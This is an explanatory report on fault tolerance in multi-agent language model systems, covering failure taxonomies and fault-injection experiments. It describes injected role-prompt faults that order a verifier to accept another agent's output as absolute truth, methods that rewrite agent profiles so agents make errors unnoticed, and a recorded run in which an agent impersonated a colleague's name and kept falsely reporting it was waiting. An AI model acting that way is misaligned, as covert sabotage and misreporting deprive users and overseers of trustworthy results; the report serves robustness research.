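# Sources of fault tolerance in multi-agent language model systems

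## What fault tolerance means when the parts are language model agents

Fault tolerance is a system's ability to complete its task correctly even when something inside or around it goes wrong. Engineers developed the idea for hardware, networks and conventional software, where a broken part often stops working or returns an error code. Multi-agent language model systems, which divide a task among several programs built on large language models, also need fault tolerance. Their parts can also fail in a way that is harder to spot, by producing fluent, well-formed text that is wrong.

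### Agents, prompts and messages

A large language model takes a text and generates a continuation. It does nothing between calls. An agent is such a model together with the software that lets it act. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) calls this software the harness. The harness assembles the text that goes into the model, carries out the tool calls that the model writes (a database query, for instance), tracks the state of the work and schedules checks. The agent runs in a loop, which *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) formally describes. The model writes some reasoning and an action, the harness performs the action, the result comes back as new text, and the model chooses its next action based on everything so far.

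Two agents can run on the same model and differ only in their tools and instructions. The role prompt, which developers usually call the system prompt, sets an agent's identity and standing instructions before work begins, for example "you check figures before they go into a report". The user prompt gives the current task.

A message is whatever one agent passes to another. Its content is often free natural language, but it can travel in a structured envelope. *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) formally models each message as having an identifier, a sender, a receiver, labels for the task, session and round, a payload, a format, a version and a time. Ordinary code can read the envelope reliably, but interpreting a free-text payload generally takes a model or a person.

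A multi-agent system is a set of agents that work on one task by exchanging messages, and its topology is the pattern of which agents send messages to which. The agents depend on one another because a request or piece of evidence from one becomes input to another.

In an invented example, a manager asks a system of three agents for a company's third-quarter sales. The planner turns the question into an instruction, the worker looks up the figure in the sales database and sends it to the verifier, and the verifier checks it and writes a one-line report. The correct answer is $4.2 million. This arrangement is common. The survey *AI Agent Systems* (2026) gives planner, executor and reviewer as its example of a multi-agent pattern for dividing and cross-checking work.

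### Fault, error and failure

Recent work on agents takes its basic vocabulary from dependability engineering, particularly from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). The paper defines a failure as the event in which a system's service departs from correct service, an error as the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault as the established or presumed cause of an error.

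In the sales example, the worker might query the database for the second quarter by mistake. That query is the fault. The figure it returns, 3.9 million dollars, is an error in the worker's state, and the error propagates when the worker sends the figure to the verifier. If the manager then reads "3.9 million" in the report, the system has failed.

Some faults never cause a failure. A fault can lie dormant until some input activates it, and an error can disappear before it does any harm, because a later step overwrites it or nothing uses the affected state. Avižienis and colleagues define fault tolerance as avoiding service failures in the presence of faults. They separate it from fault prevention, which keeps faults out of the system, and from maintenance, which relies on someone outside the system. So if a human editor corrects the sales figure before it reaches the manager, the correction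 does not show that the three agents tolerate faults, although the system of agents plus editor arguably does.

The example also shows that the terms depend on where one draws the boundary. When one component delivers a bad result, that component has failed, and its failure is an external fault for the next component. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) apply this to tool servers and the agents that call them in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*. For a multi-agent system, the useful boundary is the one around the whole system. "Failure" then means that the system does not complete its task correctly, and a wrong figure passing from worker to verifier is still only an error.

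Duan and colleagues use "self-recovery" to mean that an agent resolves an error through its own later reasoning and actions, without outside help. They distinguish this from completing the task. A worker agent could correct its query and still leave the manager without a report, for instance because doing so used up the time allowed.

### Why crashes and timeouts are an incomplete picture

Distributed computing has mature defences against faults. Checksums detect altered data, timers detect late or missing messages, retransmission replaces lost messages, and duplicate handling removes repeated ones. All of these work on a message's form, so a machine can apply them without interpreting its content.

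Content faults also predate agents. The 2004 taxonomy separates content failures, where the information delivered is wrong, from timing failures, and it separates failures that trigger a warning from those that do not. Iannillo and colleagues apply the distinction to agents' tool calls, where a well-formed reply can contain the wrong value. More of the system is open to such faults when its parts are agents. Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-FIRE*, attribute this to how agents communicate. Conventional services use rigid protocols, whereas agents coordinate in unstructured natural language, so the state of the system lies in the meaning of a conversation instead of a set of fixed variables. A sentence that gives second-quarter sales has the same form as one that gives third-quarter sales, so a parser cannot detect that an agent sent the wrong one.

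Successful delivery is therefore weaker evidence than it used to be that a message is usable. Zhou and colleagues write that a message can remain readable while its content is incomplete, out of date, corrupted or attached to the wrong task. They draw on the end-to-end principle of network design, which holds that some checks can only be done properly at the endpoints, where the purpose of the data is known. Agents therefore have to check a message against the task as well as check that it arrived.

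Even the defences that do carry over lose some of their force. Wang and colleagues give three reasons:

- An integrity check can confirm that a stored item is intact, but an intact item can still be wrong, since its correctness depends on where it came from and what it means.
- Conventional systems make retries safe by attaching a key to each request and discarding a second request with the same key. An agent's model writes the request afresh, possibly in different words, and the old key may no longer match.
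- Restoring an agent's saved state does not undo what the agent has already done in the outside world, such as making a payment.

They also describe a run that another team released from a simulated software company. An agent needed the location of a code repository from a colleague called Alex Turner. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent its question to a different colleague, and then kept reporting that it was waiting for a reply until the run ended with nothing done. The harm came from how the steps connected, and no single step looks like a familiar model error. A monitor watching for crashes would have detected little.

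In the literature on agents, a silent failure is one in which the fault raises no immediate error signal and work continues on bad information. The term has a different meaning in dependability engineering, where Avižienis and colleagues use "silent failure" for a system that delivers nothing at all and call a failure without a warning "unsignaled".

### Four sources of tolerance

If faults can occur in the meaning of a message as well as in its delivery, protection has to come from more than one source. The *MAS-FIRE* paper of February 2026 identifies four. Jia and colleagues deliberately introduced faults into running systems, a technique called fault injection, then read the logs and grouped the protective behaviour by what had made it possible. They call the groups "tiers" and label them mechanism, rule, prompt and reasoning. "Architecture" is a plainer word for the mechanism tier.

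Architectural tolerance comes from features of the system's structure, such as alternative paths by which information can reach an agent, redundant agents that vote on an answer, and critique loops, in which one agent checks another's output and sends it back for correction. Jia and colleagues describe these features as independent of the agents' reasoning. This is true of the structure itself, since a critique loop exists whichever model it uses, but whether the loop catches errors also depends on the reviewing model's reasoning.

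Rule-based tolerance comes from ordinary program code that handles messages the same way every time, such as a filter that drops any message whose identifier has already appeared. This code runs whenever its condition is met, regardless of the model's ability, but it can test only for conditions that a programmer thought to include.

Prompt-level tolerance comes from the wording of the instructions. A prompt can define the boundaries between roles, clarify an ambiguous task, or state what to do in an unusual case. *MAS-FIRE* first defines this source in terms of user prompts and later extends it to system prompts. The wider definition seems more useful, because a role prompt is the obvious place for a designer to put standing guidance.

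In reasoning-level tolerance, a model notices and repairs a problem by its own inference. It might detect that two statements contradict each other, infer missing context, or settle a disagreement by debating with other agents. Unlike in prompt-level tolerance, nobody wrote an instruction for the case. This division is good enough to work with, though the borders are not always clear. For example, *MAS-FIRE* counts a retry as architecture, although it may take only a few lines of code.

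### One sales figure, four faults

Suppose the worker finds the right figure, but the message carrying it to the verifier is lost. A rule that makes the program resend the stored copy if nothing has arrived after a minute handles this well. Architecture can also help by giving the verifier another route to the same information, such as a shared store where the worker leaves its results. Reasoning helps less, because a model does nothing until the harness calls it, and a harness that waits for the missing message never calls the verifier. If the harness does call the verifier without the figure, the model may ask for it or make one up. Forbidding estimates in the role prompt makes the model more likely to ask.

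A message that arrives twice is often harmless, since a verifier that receives "4.2 million" twice can still report 4.2 million. It causes harm if the model treats the copies as the sales of two regional offices and adds them to get 8.4 million. A rule that compares identifiers removes the second copy before any model processes it. The rule stops working if the harness reruns the worker and the model writes the message in new words under a new identifier. The verifier then has to infer from the content that both messages report the same sales, perhaps helped by a prompt specifying that exactly one figure will come. Adding a second verifier does not obviously help, because it would receive the same two messages and could make the same mistake.

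The wrong quarter is the hardest of these cases for conventional defences. The message "3.9 million" arrives once, on time and undamaged, so timers and duplicate filters don't catch it. A designer could require the worker to state the period in a separate field and have code compare it with the period requested. This check catches a second-quarter figure labelled as second-quarter, but not one mislabelled as third-quarter. A redundant worker that does its own lookup is more likely to expose the error, unless both workers make the same mistake. If the company's financial year starts in April and both assume calendar quarters, they will agree on the same wrong number. Errors that several agents tend to make on the same cases are called correlated errors, and they limit what any form of redundancy can do.

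A critique loop might also catch the wrong quarter, but the reviewer needs something to compare the figure with. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) centre their account on this point in *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*. They argue that recovery depends on how much of what a stage needs it can rebuild from the original problem. In a strict pipeline, each stage sees only its predecessor's message, so it has nothing to check a faulty message against. A verifier that receives only "3.9 million" cannot catch the mistake, however capable its model is. If it has the manager's question and the message names the quarter, it can see the mismatch, and with access to the database it can repeat the lookup. The topology therefore determines what information the model can reason with.

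In the last case, the fault is a line added to the verifier's role prompt, ordering it to accept the worker's figures as correct. *MAS-FIRE* injects this type of fault as "blind trust", with wording such as "accept all input from Agent X as absolute truth". The fault is dormant as long as the worker is right, and has no effect on the report. It becomes dangerous when a second fault, such as the wrong quarter, gives the verifier something it should reject. The design still includes the critique loop, but the verifier no longer sends anything back. Prompt-level tolerance is weak here because the prompt itself is damaged. A rule that compares period fields still works, since code does not depend on the role prompt, and so does another verifier with an undamaged prompt. Within the original verifier, the remaining protection is for the model to disobey its instructions, which is uncomfortable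 to rely on.

Suppose that the last two faults occur together in a system with all of these protections, and the report still reads 4.2 million. The comparison of period fields may have rejected the wrong figure. The redundant worker's answer may have outweighed it. The verifier's model may have disregarded the instruction to trust. Or the harness may have rerun the worker for an unrelated reason, and the model, whose output can vary between runs, may have picked the right quarter this time. The final answer is the same in every case. Jia and colleagues raise this problem by asking whether a system succeeded because it is robust or because of a lucky retry. The 2004 taxonomy uses the term "unintentional redundancy" for a related possibility, in which spare capacity that nobody added for protection still stops an error.

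When a system survives a fault, the record of the run does not always show which part was responsible. Duan and colleagues describe an agent that has already established which of two products meets the requirements, yet keeps switching between their pages. It eventually selects the right one without ever identifying the switching as an error. Comparison with a matched clean run, meaning the same task, model and system without the fault, can show how much harm the fault did, but not which part limited that harm. This matters to anyone who has to change the system, because switching to a cheaper model may be safe if a duplicate filter limited the harm, but removes the protection if the model's own reasoning did.

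## The faults these systems have to survive

Protection against lost messages may not help with incorrect ones, so it matters which faults occur in multi-agent systems. Researchers have compiled several lists of these faults, which overlap less than one might expect, mainly because they are based on different material: logs of real runs, earlier publications, communication standards and transcripts of debates.

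### Failures found in execution logs

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, built the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) from execution traces, the step-by-step logs of what each agent wrote and did. They used grounded theory, a social science method in which researchers draw categories from the material instead of fixing them beforehand. Human experts read 150 traces, labelled what had gone wrong, compared their labels and revised the definitions. Their agreement reached 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

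Reading traces by hand is slow, so the team gave the definitions to a language model. Its labels agreed with the experts' at a kappa of 0.77, and it annotated 1,642 traces from seven open-source frameworks. On systems not used to build the taxonomy, agreement was 0.79. The latest version of the paper, from October 2025, lists 14 failure modes in three groups.

| Group | Failure mode | What goes wrong | Share |
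|---|---|---|---|
| System design issues (44.2%) | Disobey task specification | The work breaks a stated requirement | 11.8% |
| | Disobey role specification | An agent acts outside its role | 1.5% |
| | Step repetition | Agents redo steps they have already completed | 15.7% |
| | Loss of conversation history | An agent loses recent context and reverts to an earlier state | 2.8% |
| | Unaware of termination conditions | Agents do not recognise when to stop | 12.4% |
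| Inter-agent misalignment (32.3%) | Conversation reset | A dialogue restarts without good reason | 2.2% |
| | Fail to ask for clarification | An agent goes ahead on unclear or incomplete data | 6.8% |
| | Task derailment | The work drifts away from its objective | 7.4% |
| | Information withholding | An agent keeps back something that others need | 0.85% |
| | Ignored other agent's input | An agent disregards a colleague's contribution | 1.9% |
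| | Reasoning-action mismatch | An agent's action does not follow from its stated reasoning | 13.2% |
| Task verification (23.5%) | Premature termination | Work stops before the agents meet the objective | 6.2% |
| | No or incomplete verification | Nobody properly checks the result | 8.2% |
| | Incorrect verification | A check takes place but does not validate what it should | 9.1% |

The percentages are shares of all recorded failures, and one run can contribute several. The same document also contains a chart showing 41.8%, 36.9% and 21.3%, which covers only the first 30 traces from each of the seven systems, and an older diagram showing 37.2%, 31.4% and 31.4%. Liu (2026), in *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems*, still quotes the figures from the smaller sample. Verification is clearly the smallest group in the latest count but ties for second place in the older diagram, so the choice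 of figures affects the conclusions.

Even the latest shares come from a particular set of systems, running on models from 2025 or earlier, and a different mix of frameworks would have produced different totals. AppWorld, in which a supervisor directs agents that each operate one app, often stopped too early, while OpenManus tended to repeat steps. MetaGPT and ChatDev both simulate a software company, but on the same programming tasks MetaGPT had 60–68% fewer failures than ChatDev in the first two groups and 1.56 times as many in verification.

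The labelling model also adds uncertainty. *MAESTRO* (2026), which presents a test suite for multi-agent systems, reports that language models used as judges can disagree about the detailed cause of a failure even when given identical inputs and definitions. The comparison is not exact, because those judges saw only the system's final response and the correct answer, whereas the MAST annotator works from traces. Still, this disagreement is a reason to trust the broad groups more than small differences between modes.

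Some failure modes also depend on how the agents run. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) compares MAST with failures among agents that each keep a private state. It finds that loss of conversation history, conversation reset and step repetition (the most frequent mode in MAST) require a shared process, so they do not arise when each agent holds its own context. Separated agents have other problems that MAST does not cover, such as when one agent has a useful capability that the others never discover.

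### Faults designed for injection

Jia and colleagues derived 15 types of fault that they could introduce on purpose, drawing on a review of evaluations, benchmarks and specialised failure studies. They grouped the types by whether the fault arises inside one agent or between agents.

Eight types arise inside an agent, and two of these concern planning. An inexecutable plan contains steps that cannot run, for example because two tasks wait for each other or a step names a nonexistent tool. Critical information loss removes a constraint or parameter from an otherwise usable plan. Jia and colleagues define this as a planning fault but discuss it as a memory fault in their results, which matters when reading their scores by category. The memory faults are memory loss, which deletes parts of the conversation history, and context length violation, which compresses the context beyond what the agent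 can effectively process.

The only reasoning fault is hallucination, which covers invented facts, false intermediate steps, and the removal of doubt, as when "likely" becomes a definite statement. The remaining three types are action faults, which occur when an agent uses tools. In a tool selection error, the agent calls the wrong tool, such as a web search when it needed a calculator. In a parameter filling error, it supplies a value of the right type but with the wrong content, such as swapped map coordinates. In a parameter format error, it gets the syntax of the call wrong, so the tool rejects the call immediately.

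Seven types of fault arise between agents. Blind trust, illustrated by the damaged verifier prompt in the sales example, is a configuration fault. So is role ambiguity, in which one prompt combines conflicting roles such as developer and tester. Each may alter only one agent's prompt, but Jia and colleagues classify both as faults between agents because roles determine how agents rely on one another.

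Instruction faults damage the user's request, which all the agents share. Instruction ambiguity makes the request vague, for example by replacing "Sort by revenue descending" with "Organize the data appropriately". Instruction logic conflict adds incompatible requirements. The paper's example asks for a 10% discount on orders over $100 but also limits the discount to $5. Ten per cent of such an order is more than $10, so no program can satisfy both requirements literally. A programmer might read the second as a cap and give every qualifying customer $5 off. Evaluators have to judge what the user wanted before they can say whether that counts as tolerating the fault, and the same problem arises in any test with a damaged instruction.

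The three communication faults change where messages go or how often they arrive. A message cycle sends a message back to its sender, a message storm delivers many copies, and broadcast amplification passes a message to agents that don't need it.

Experimenters introduce the faults on this list themselves, so they know what caused the resulting trouble. However, the list does not show how often each fault occurs. The MAST shares cannot supply these frequencies because the two sets of categories do not correspond. For example, "fail to ask for clarification" could result from instruction ambiguity, critical information loss or neither. The list also includes no communication fault that simply drops or delays a message, although loss and delay are standard problems in any network.

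### From the network to the result

Zhou and colleagues fill that gap with a taxonomy that follows a communication fault through four stages. The source is where the disturbance begins. The symptom is what the receiving agent can observe, the consequence is the resulting change in the system's state or behaviour, and the outcome is whether the task succeeds. In the sales example, a congested network might delay the worker's message (source) until it misses the verifier's deadline (symptom). The verifier then writes its report without the figure (consequence), and the manager gets no usable answer (outcome).

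To build the taxonomy, they extracted 57 descriptions of faults and effects from 31 standards, protocol specifications and earlier studies, and reduced them to 43 candidate concepts. Two researchers independently coded each candidate by source, symptom and consequence, with kappas between 0.79 and 0.86, and a third settled the disagreements. Of the 29 final categories, 20 are sources in the lower layers of a network, from damaged cables to expired connections. Two are groups of consequences, one for disrupted execution and one for degraded evidence, plans or decisions. The other seven are the families of symptoms that a receiver can see:

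- Timeliness: a message arrives late or misses its deadline.
- Availability: a required message never arrives.
- Semantic integrity: the receiver can process the message, but its meaning has changed or it belongs to another task.
- Parseability and completeness: the receiver cannot parse the message, or required content is missing.
- Multiplicity and idempotency: a request or delivery is repeated. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect.)
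- Ordering and freshness: messages arrive out of order or describe an outdated state.
- Contract validity: fields, data types or relations break the format that the receiver expects.

Experiments support separating the source of a fault from its symptom. Zhou and colleagues disturbed the lower layers in 3,600 runs, and 36.0% of the runs showed none of the symptoms they tracked. Duplicated packets did not directly produce duplicated messages, presumably because the lower layers discard extra packets, but retries by the application consistently did. Of the runs with a fixed delay, 58.3% showed late delivery and 41.7% showed a timeout. Packet loss, broken connections and several other sources also led to timeouts. A receiver that gets nothing before its deadline therefore cannot determine the cause, and any agent-level defence has to work from the symptom.

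The later stages are just as loosely connected. In a separate experiment, the team applied faults directly to the messages between agents in 15,882 runs. They recorded a consequence in 89.4% of the runs, and 80.2% of the runs failed. The failure rate includes tasks that might have failed without any fault, so it overstates the harm. In 1,457 runs, however, the task succeeded even though the fault had a recorded consequence, so those are the runs in which to look for fault tolerance.

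The taxonomy leaves out errors that come purely from a model's reasoning. If a worker misreads the sales table and sends the wrong figure over a perfect connection, that is not a communication fault under the taxonomy.

### Errors in group deliberation

In some multi-agent systems, agents debate the same question over several rounds instead of passing work from one to the next. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied how these debates go wrong. They ran 7,300 task instances, including programming problems and questions on medicine, finance and ethics. The final answer was wrong in 3,543 instances. Of those, 3,211 had lasted more than one round, and the researchers based their taxonomy of failures on them.

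The researchers fixed six broad categories in advance: reasoning and task understanding, communication and deliberation, consensus and decision, recovery and correction, coordination, and the use of tools and evidence. Language models then summarised each debate, proposed labels and grouped similar ones, while people removed redundant labels and clarified the rest. This produced 24 narrower labels, some of which were divided further, giving 11 sub-labels in total. One debate can receive several labels, and the same behaviour can fall under different categories depending on its effect. For example, an answer that drifts from round to round is a consensus problem if it makes the group's agreement unstable, but a recovery problem if it leads the agents to abandon a correction they had already found.

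To check the taxonomy, three annotators who had not yet seen it described what went wrong in each of 200 failed debates. Of the errors they named, 93.4% matched one of its detailed labels. This is good coverage for debates of this kind, but Pitre and colleagues note that their material does not fully capture software development or agents that work mainly through shared files and memory.

Recovery problems appeared in 94.9% of the failed debates and consensus problems in 83.4%. In a sample of 500 successful debates, 91.2% also contained at least one error. Reasoning errors appeared in 35% of both successes and failures, and errors with tools or evidence appeared in 39% of successes and 38% of failures. Recovery problems, however, appeared in 37% of successes and 94% of failures in this comparison. The largest relative difference was in persistent wrong framing, in which the group keeps misinterpreting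 the question. It appeared in 8% of successes and 60% of failures.

Part of the difference in recovery follows from the definition, since a debate that ends on a wrong answer has failed to correct it. Pitre and colleagues hid the outcome from the labelling model to reduce this effect, but a model that recognises a wrong answer may still guess the outcome. The equal rates of reasoning error do not have this problem, and they suggest that groups in these debates could usually recover from an initial mistake and that success depended more on how they responded to it.

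### A missing defence is not a cause

One run that Zhou and colleagues traced shows why a list of failures cannot serve as a list of faults. In a task on a Reddit-style discussion site, an agent gathered evidence and sent it to a verifier, and the experimenters removed part of the message in transit. The rest was still readable but lacked three required evidence fields. The verifier accepted it, and nothing in the system signalled a problem. The final answer happened to match the expected text, but the run failed because the task also required the supporting evidence.

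Someone applying MAST to this run would probably choose "no or incomplete verification" or "incorrect verification". Either label would be fair, because the verifier should have rejected the message, but neither would record that part of the message had been lost. The same label would fit if the first agent had left out the three fields, or if a program had cut them off to save space. If the message had arrived intact, the verifier's failure to check it properly would have done no harm.

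"Partial message" describes the cause of the problem, and "incomplete verification" describes a missing defence against it. The two also call for different repairs. A stricter verifier would catch all three versions of the problem but could not restore the lost evidence. A more reliable connection would prevent only the version that occurred. The distinction is essential in a study of fault tolerance because the purpose is to detect missing defences. Counting a missing defence as a fault would confuse the defences being tested with the faults used to test them.

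MAST includes both causes and symptoms. Loss of conversation history resembles a cause and is close to the memory loss that Jia and colleagues inject. Step repetition is a symptom with many possible causes. Cemri and colleagues acknowledge that similar behaviour can have different causes: an agent may lack information because another agent withheld it, or because it ignored the information or lost it from its own context.

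Other researchers have had the same difficulty applying the labels. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a chain of agents that settled on a confident probability even though the later stages had never checked whether the earlier evidence had any substance. The paper classifies this as inadequate output checking, which is accurate but does not explain the weak evidence. In another case, agents converged on a midpoint between their estimates, and no single MAST mode fitted cleanly.

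### Sorting faults by the trace they leave

Sorting faults by the evidence available while the system is running helps in judging protections, because a defence can respond only to what it can detect. Four categories cover the faults described here.

| Trace | What the system can observe | Typical faults |
|---|---|---|
| Missing message | Expected information has not arrived | Non-delivery, missed deadline, message cycle as seen by the intended receiver |
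| Malformed message | The message or its envelope breaks a rule that code can check | Parameter format error, broken contract, repeated identifier, wrong recipient, excessive length |
| Well-formed but wrong content | Everything looks normal, and only the meaning is wrong | Hallucination, wrong tool or value, lost constraint, memory loss, unmarked outdated data |
| Corrupted instruction | An agent's role prompt or the user's request is itself defective | Blind trust, role ambiguity, logic conflict, instruction ambiguity |

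"Malformed" has a broad meaning here that includes the copies in a message storm. Each copy may be readable, but code can detect the repeated identifier just as it detects a missing bracket. A reworded duplicate with a new identifier counts as wrong content.

Corrupted instructions, meaning faults in the standing role prompt or the user's original task, have their own category because they change how an agent treats every message it receives. An instruction that the planner garbles while delegating is ordinary wrong content, since the other agents can still compare it with the task. The system can detect a changed role prompt by comparing it with a stored original. If the user's request was vague from the start, there is no correct original to compare it with, so the system can only ask the user or guess.

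The table omits the verification failures in MAST and most of the recovery and consensus problems in debates, because these describe how a system responded to a fault.

A fault's category also depends on the system it occurs in. In the Reddit run, the shortened message counted as well-formed because no code compared it with a list of required fields. If the system had such a list, the message would have counted as malformed, and a program could have rejected it before the verifier's model read it.

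## How faults are injected and tolerance is measured

Real faults are often too rare to wait for, so studies of tolerance rely on fault injection. The location of an injected fault matters as much as its type, because it determines which correct information survives. Suppose the worker in the sales example writes "4.2 million" and an experimenter changes the figure on its way to the verifier. The worker still has the right number and could send it again. If the experimenter alters the worker's role prompt instead, the system may never produce the right number.

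### Faulty agents and faulty messages

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, developed one method for each of these situations. AutoTransform rewrites an agent's profile, or role prompt, so that the agent makes mistakes itself. A language model reads the profile to identify the agent's task, lists ways to get that task wrong without other agents noticing, and writes a new profile that keeps the agent's original functions but adds those errors.

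Instructing an agent to make mistakes works on any agent without manual editing, but it gives little control over how many mistakes the agent makes. An agent told to put errors in 20% of its lines of code may put in more, fewer or none. Huang and colleagues report that agents instructed this way could lose track of the instruction as the conversation grew and start obeying other agents' requests for corrections. A system could then look tolerant only because the faulty agent was making fewer mistakes.

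AutoInject corrupts the messages an agent sends without changing the agent itself. The experimenter sets the probability that a message is faulty (P_m) and the share of lines or sentences to corrupt within a faulty message (P_e). For each chosen line, a model receives the task, the type of error and the line itself, and writes a wrong version to replace it. By default, P_m is 1.0, P_e is 0.2, and the errors are "semantic", meaning the new line is well formed but does not do what the instruction required.

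Different settings of the two rates can corrupt the same number of lines but spread them differently across messages. If an agent sends ten messages of 20 lines each, the default settings corrupt four lines in every message, or 40 in total. With P_m at 0.5 and P_e at 0.4, the expected total is still 40, but about five messages arrive intact. Under the default settings, another agent that spots an error and asks for a correction gets a corrupted reply, so these settings represent an agent that is always unreliable, which is a harsher test than a single mistake.

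### Prompts, responses and routes

Jia and colleagues inject their 15 types of fault in three ways. One is prompt modification, which changes either the role prompts before the agents start or the user's request as it enters the system. A model rewrites the request according to set rules. Blind trust has no effect on its own, so the researchers combined it with a second fault. In Table-Critic, a system that answers questions about tables, they ordered the judging agent to accept the generating agent's output and then inserted errors into that output. The resulting score measures the response to both faults together.

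Response rewriting intercepts an agent's output and changes it before it reaches another agent or a tool. For faults of meaning, such as hallucination, a second model, GPT-5-mini, edits the text according to a template while keeping it fluent, so how noticeable the fault is depends partly on how well GPT-5-mini writes. Structural faults, such as memory loss or a parameter format error, need only ordinary code. Routing manipulation, which produces the communication faults, also needs only ordinary code.

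Zhou and colleagues place their interceptor between the sender and the receiver. A fault f with settings θ turns a message m and the runtime's state S into an altered pair, (m, S) → (m′, S′). The state includes, for example, the queue of waiting messages, so the scheme covers messages that are shortened, lost or delivered again. The interceptor does not touch the agents' reasoning, their tools or their calls to the model provider.

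### Damaged replies from the model

An agent usually gets its model's output by sending a request over the network to an API. AgentChaos, which Gou Tan, Zhensu Sun and colleagues presented in an August 2026 paper, alters the replies to these requests. It works inside the software library that handles the network traffic, so the agents' code stays the same.

The tool can inject six types of fault: a server error, a timeout, an empty reply, a reply cut off at 30% of its length, garbled characters, and a reply in the wrong format. Each can affect either the ordinary text or a tool call in the reply. The fault can occur once, on every call, on each call with 30% probability, or only on the first three calls. These choices give 48 combinations, and the tool adds eight compound faults and nine settings that vary the fault's position.

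Averaged over these settings, MapCoder, a pipeline of agents that write code, lost 48.6 percentage points on the HumanEval programming problems when it ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Three other multi-agent systems lost between 18 and 24 points. In AgentChaos's own figures, MapCoder loses the most of the four systems with every model tested, but EvoMAC loses the least with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the second most with GPT-5.2. The ranking of systems therefore varies by model, although the AgentChaos project page claims that it is identical for all four models.

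Cut-off replies did the most damage, and the diagnostic methods identified them with only 4.3% accuracy. Server errors and timeouts did less damage because systems detected them and retried the calls. When the fault occurred on every call, retrying could not help, and the differences between architectures largely disappeared.

### Confirming that a fault took effect

A scheduled fault does not always occur. Of the 16,200 faulted runs in the main experiment by Zhou and colleagues, 318 ended before the message the interceptor was supposed to alter, so the researchers excluded them. Iannillo and colleagues, who inject faults into tool calls, found that no fault occurred in 55 of 450 runs, sometimes because the agent never called a tool. Excluding those runs increased the measured drop in task score from 60% to 67%.

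The injection software could also cause problems itself, so Zhou and colleagues pass their clean runs through the same interceptor, set to change nothing. Iannillo and colleagues compare a similar do-nothing setting with runs that have no interceptor and find no significant difference.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) automated the check in *When Agentic Executions Fail* for their benchmark AgentChaosBench, which is unrelated to AgentChaos. A program compares each faulted run with a clean run on the same input and looks for the expected sign of the fault. A looping fault, for instance, must produce at least three identical tool calls. Delays between agents were harder to confirm. The researchers added about 15 seconds, but the measured difference from the clean run ranged from −3 to +26 seconds because the receiving agent's own work varied in duration.

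Such variation can also make a fault's effect look larger than it is. Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues (2026) present a tool that records runs and injects faults into messages, tool calls and model calls in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*. They delayed one message by one second in ChatDev, the simulated software company, and runs took 59.2 seconds longer on average. The median increase was only 6.6 seconds, so a few very long runs account for most of the average. The delay may have caused extra work in those runs, but ordinary variation could produce a similar average if running times already differ by a minute.

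### Three experiments on multi-agent systems

Huang and colleagues tested six existing systems. MetaGPT and Self-collaboration are linear, with messages passing one way along a chain. Camel and SPP are flat, with agents talking back and forth as equals. MAD and AgentVerse are hierarchical and combine both kinds of communication. The tasks are 164 programming problems, 50 arithmetic questions with hidden traps, 100 ambiguous sentences to translate and 80 comparisons of chatbot answers. One agent at a time is faulty, and the others are not told. The systems run on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, but the tests of different error rates and types use only GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 also generates the injected errors in all the tests.

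Both models are now well out of date. An agent on a current model might follow a faulty profile more closely, but the other agents might also detect more of the errors, so the age of the models could bias the results in either direction.

The systems also differ in ways other than structure. Self-collaboration and SPP handle only programming, so MetaGPT is the only linear system and Camel the only flat one on the other three tasks. The faulty agent's role also varies. It is the only coder in Self-collaboration but one of two debaters in MAD, so MAD's judge still receives an answer from the unaltered debater. If MAD's performance drops less, the reason could be this second answer rather than the hierarchy.

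Jia and colleagues tested three systems, each on a benchmark from its own field. MetaGPT writes code in a fixed sequence of roles that share a pool of messages. Table-Critic puts each answer through a critique loop. Camel pairs a "user" agent with an "assistant" agent, here to shop on a simulated website. The last two columns give the share of tasks each system solved without faults.

| System | Benchmark | Tasks | With GPT-5 | With DeepSeek-V3 |
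|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | HumanEval (programming) | 164 | 99.0% | 89.0% |
| Table-Critic | WikiTableQuestions (questions about tables) | 400 | 87.0% | 78.3% |
| Camel | WebShop (online shopping) | 251 | 37.8% | 33.0% |

In this design, architecture and task change together. If Table-Critic survives a bad plan more often than MetaGPT, the reason may be its critique loop, or it may be that answering a question about a table depends less on a plan than writing a program does. Running MetaGPT on the table questions would help separate these explanations, but the experiment does not include this. Comparisons between GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 within one system are safer because the architecture and tasks stay the same. Communication faults were possible only in MetaGPT because the other two systems have no separate communication module, so the results do not show how well other architectures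 tolerate them.

Zhou and colleagues avoid this confusion by building three topologies in one framework, AutoGen, and giving each the same 100 tasks. The tasks come from a shopping site, a site administration panel, a Reddit-style forum, software repair and office work. In the Sequential topology, a planner instructs a worker, the worker sends its evidence to a verifier, and the verifier reports to an agent that makes the decision. Flat is the same chain with an extra direct link from the worker to the deciding agent. Hierarchical has a supervisor that delegates to the worker and checks the evidence itself. Huang and colleagues define "flat" and "hierarchical" differently.

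The researchers leave the initial task assignment (I1) alone, because without it the agents may never start. They inject faults at three later points:

- I2, where one agent sends a request for action
- I3, where a result from a tool or website comes back
- I4, where the worker hands over its evidence

The main experiment has seven conditions. One has no fault, one loses the request at I2, and five disrupt the evidence at I4 by removing part of it, corrupting it, replacing it with an old version, delaying it past its deadline or losing it. Each condition is run on 100 tasks with three topologies, three model configurations (DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-9B) and three repetitions, which makes 18,900 runs. Another 5,400 runs test faults at I3, 3,780 trace network problems to their symptoms and 1,098 test protections, for a total of just over 29,000.

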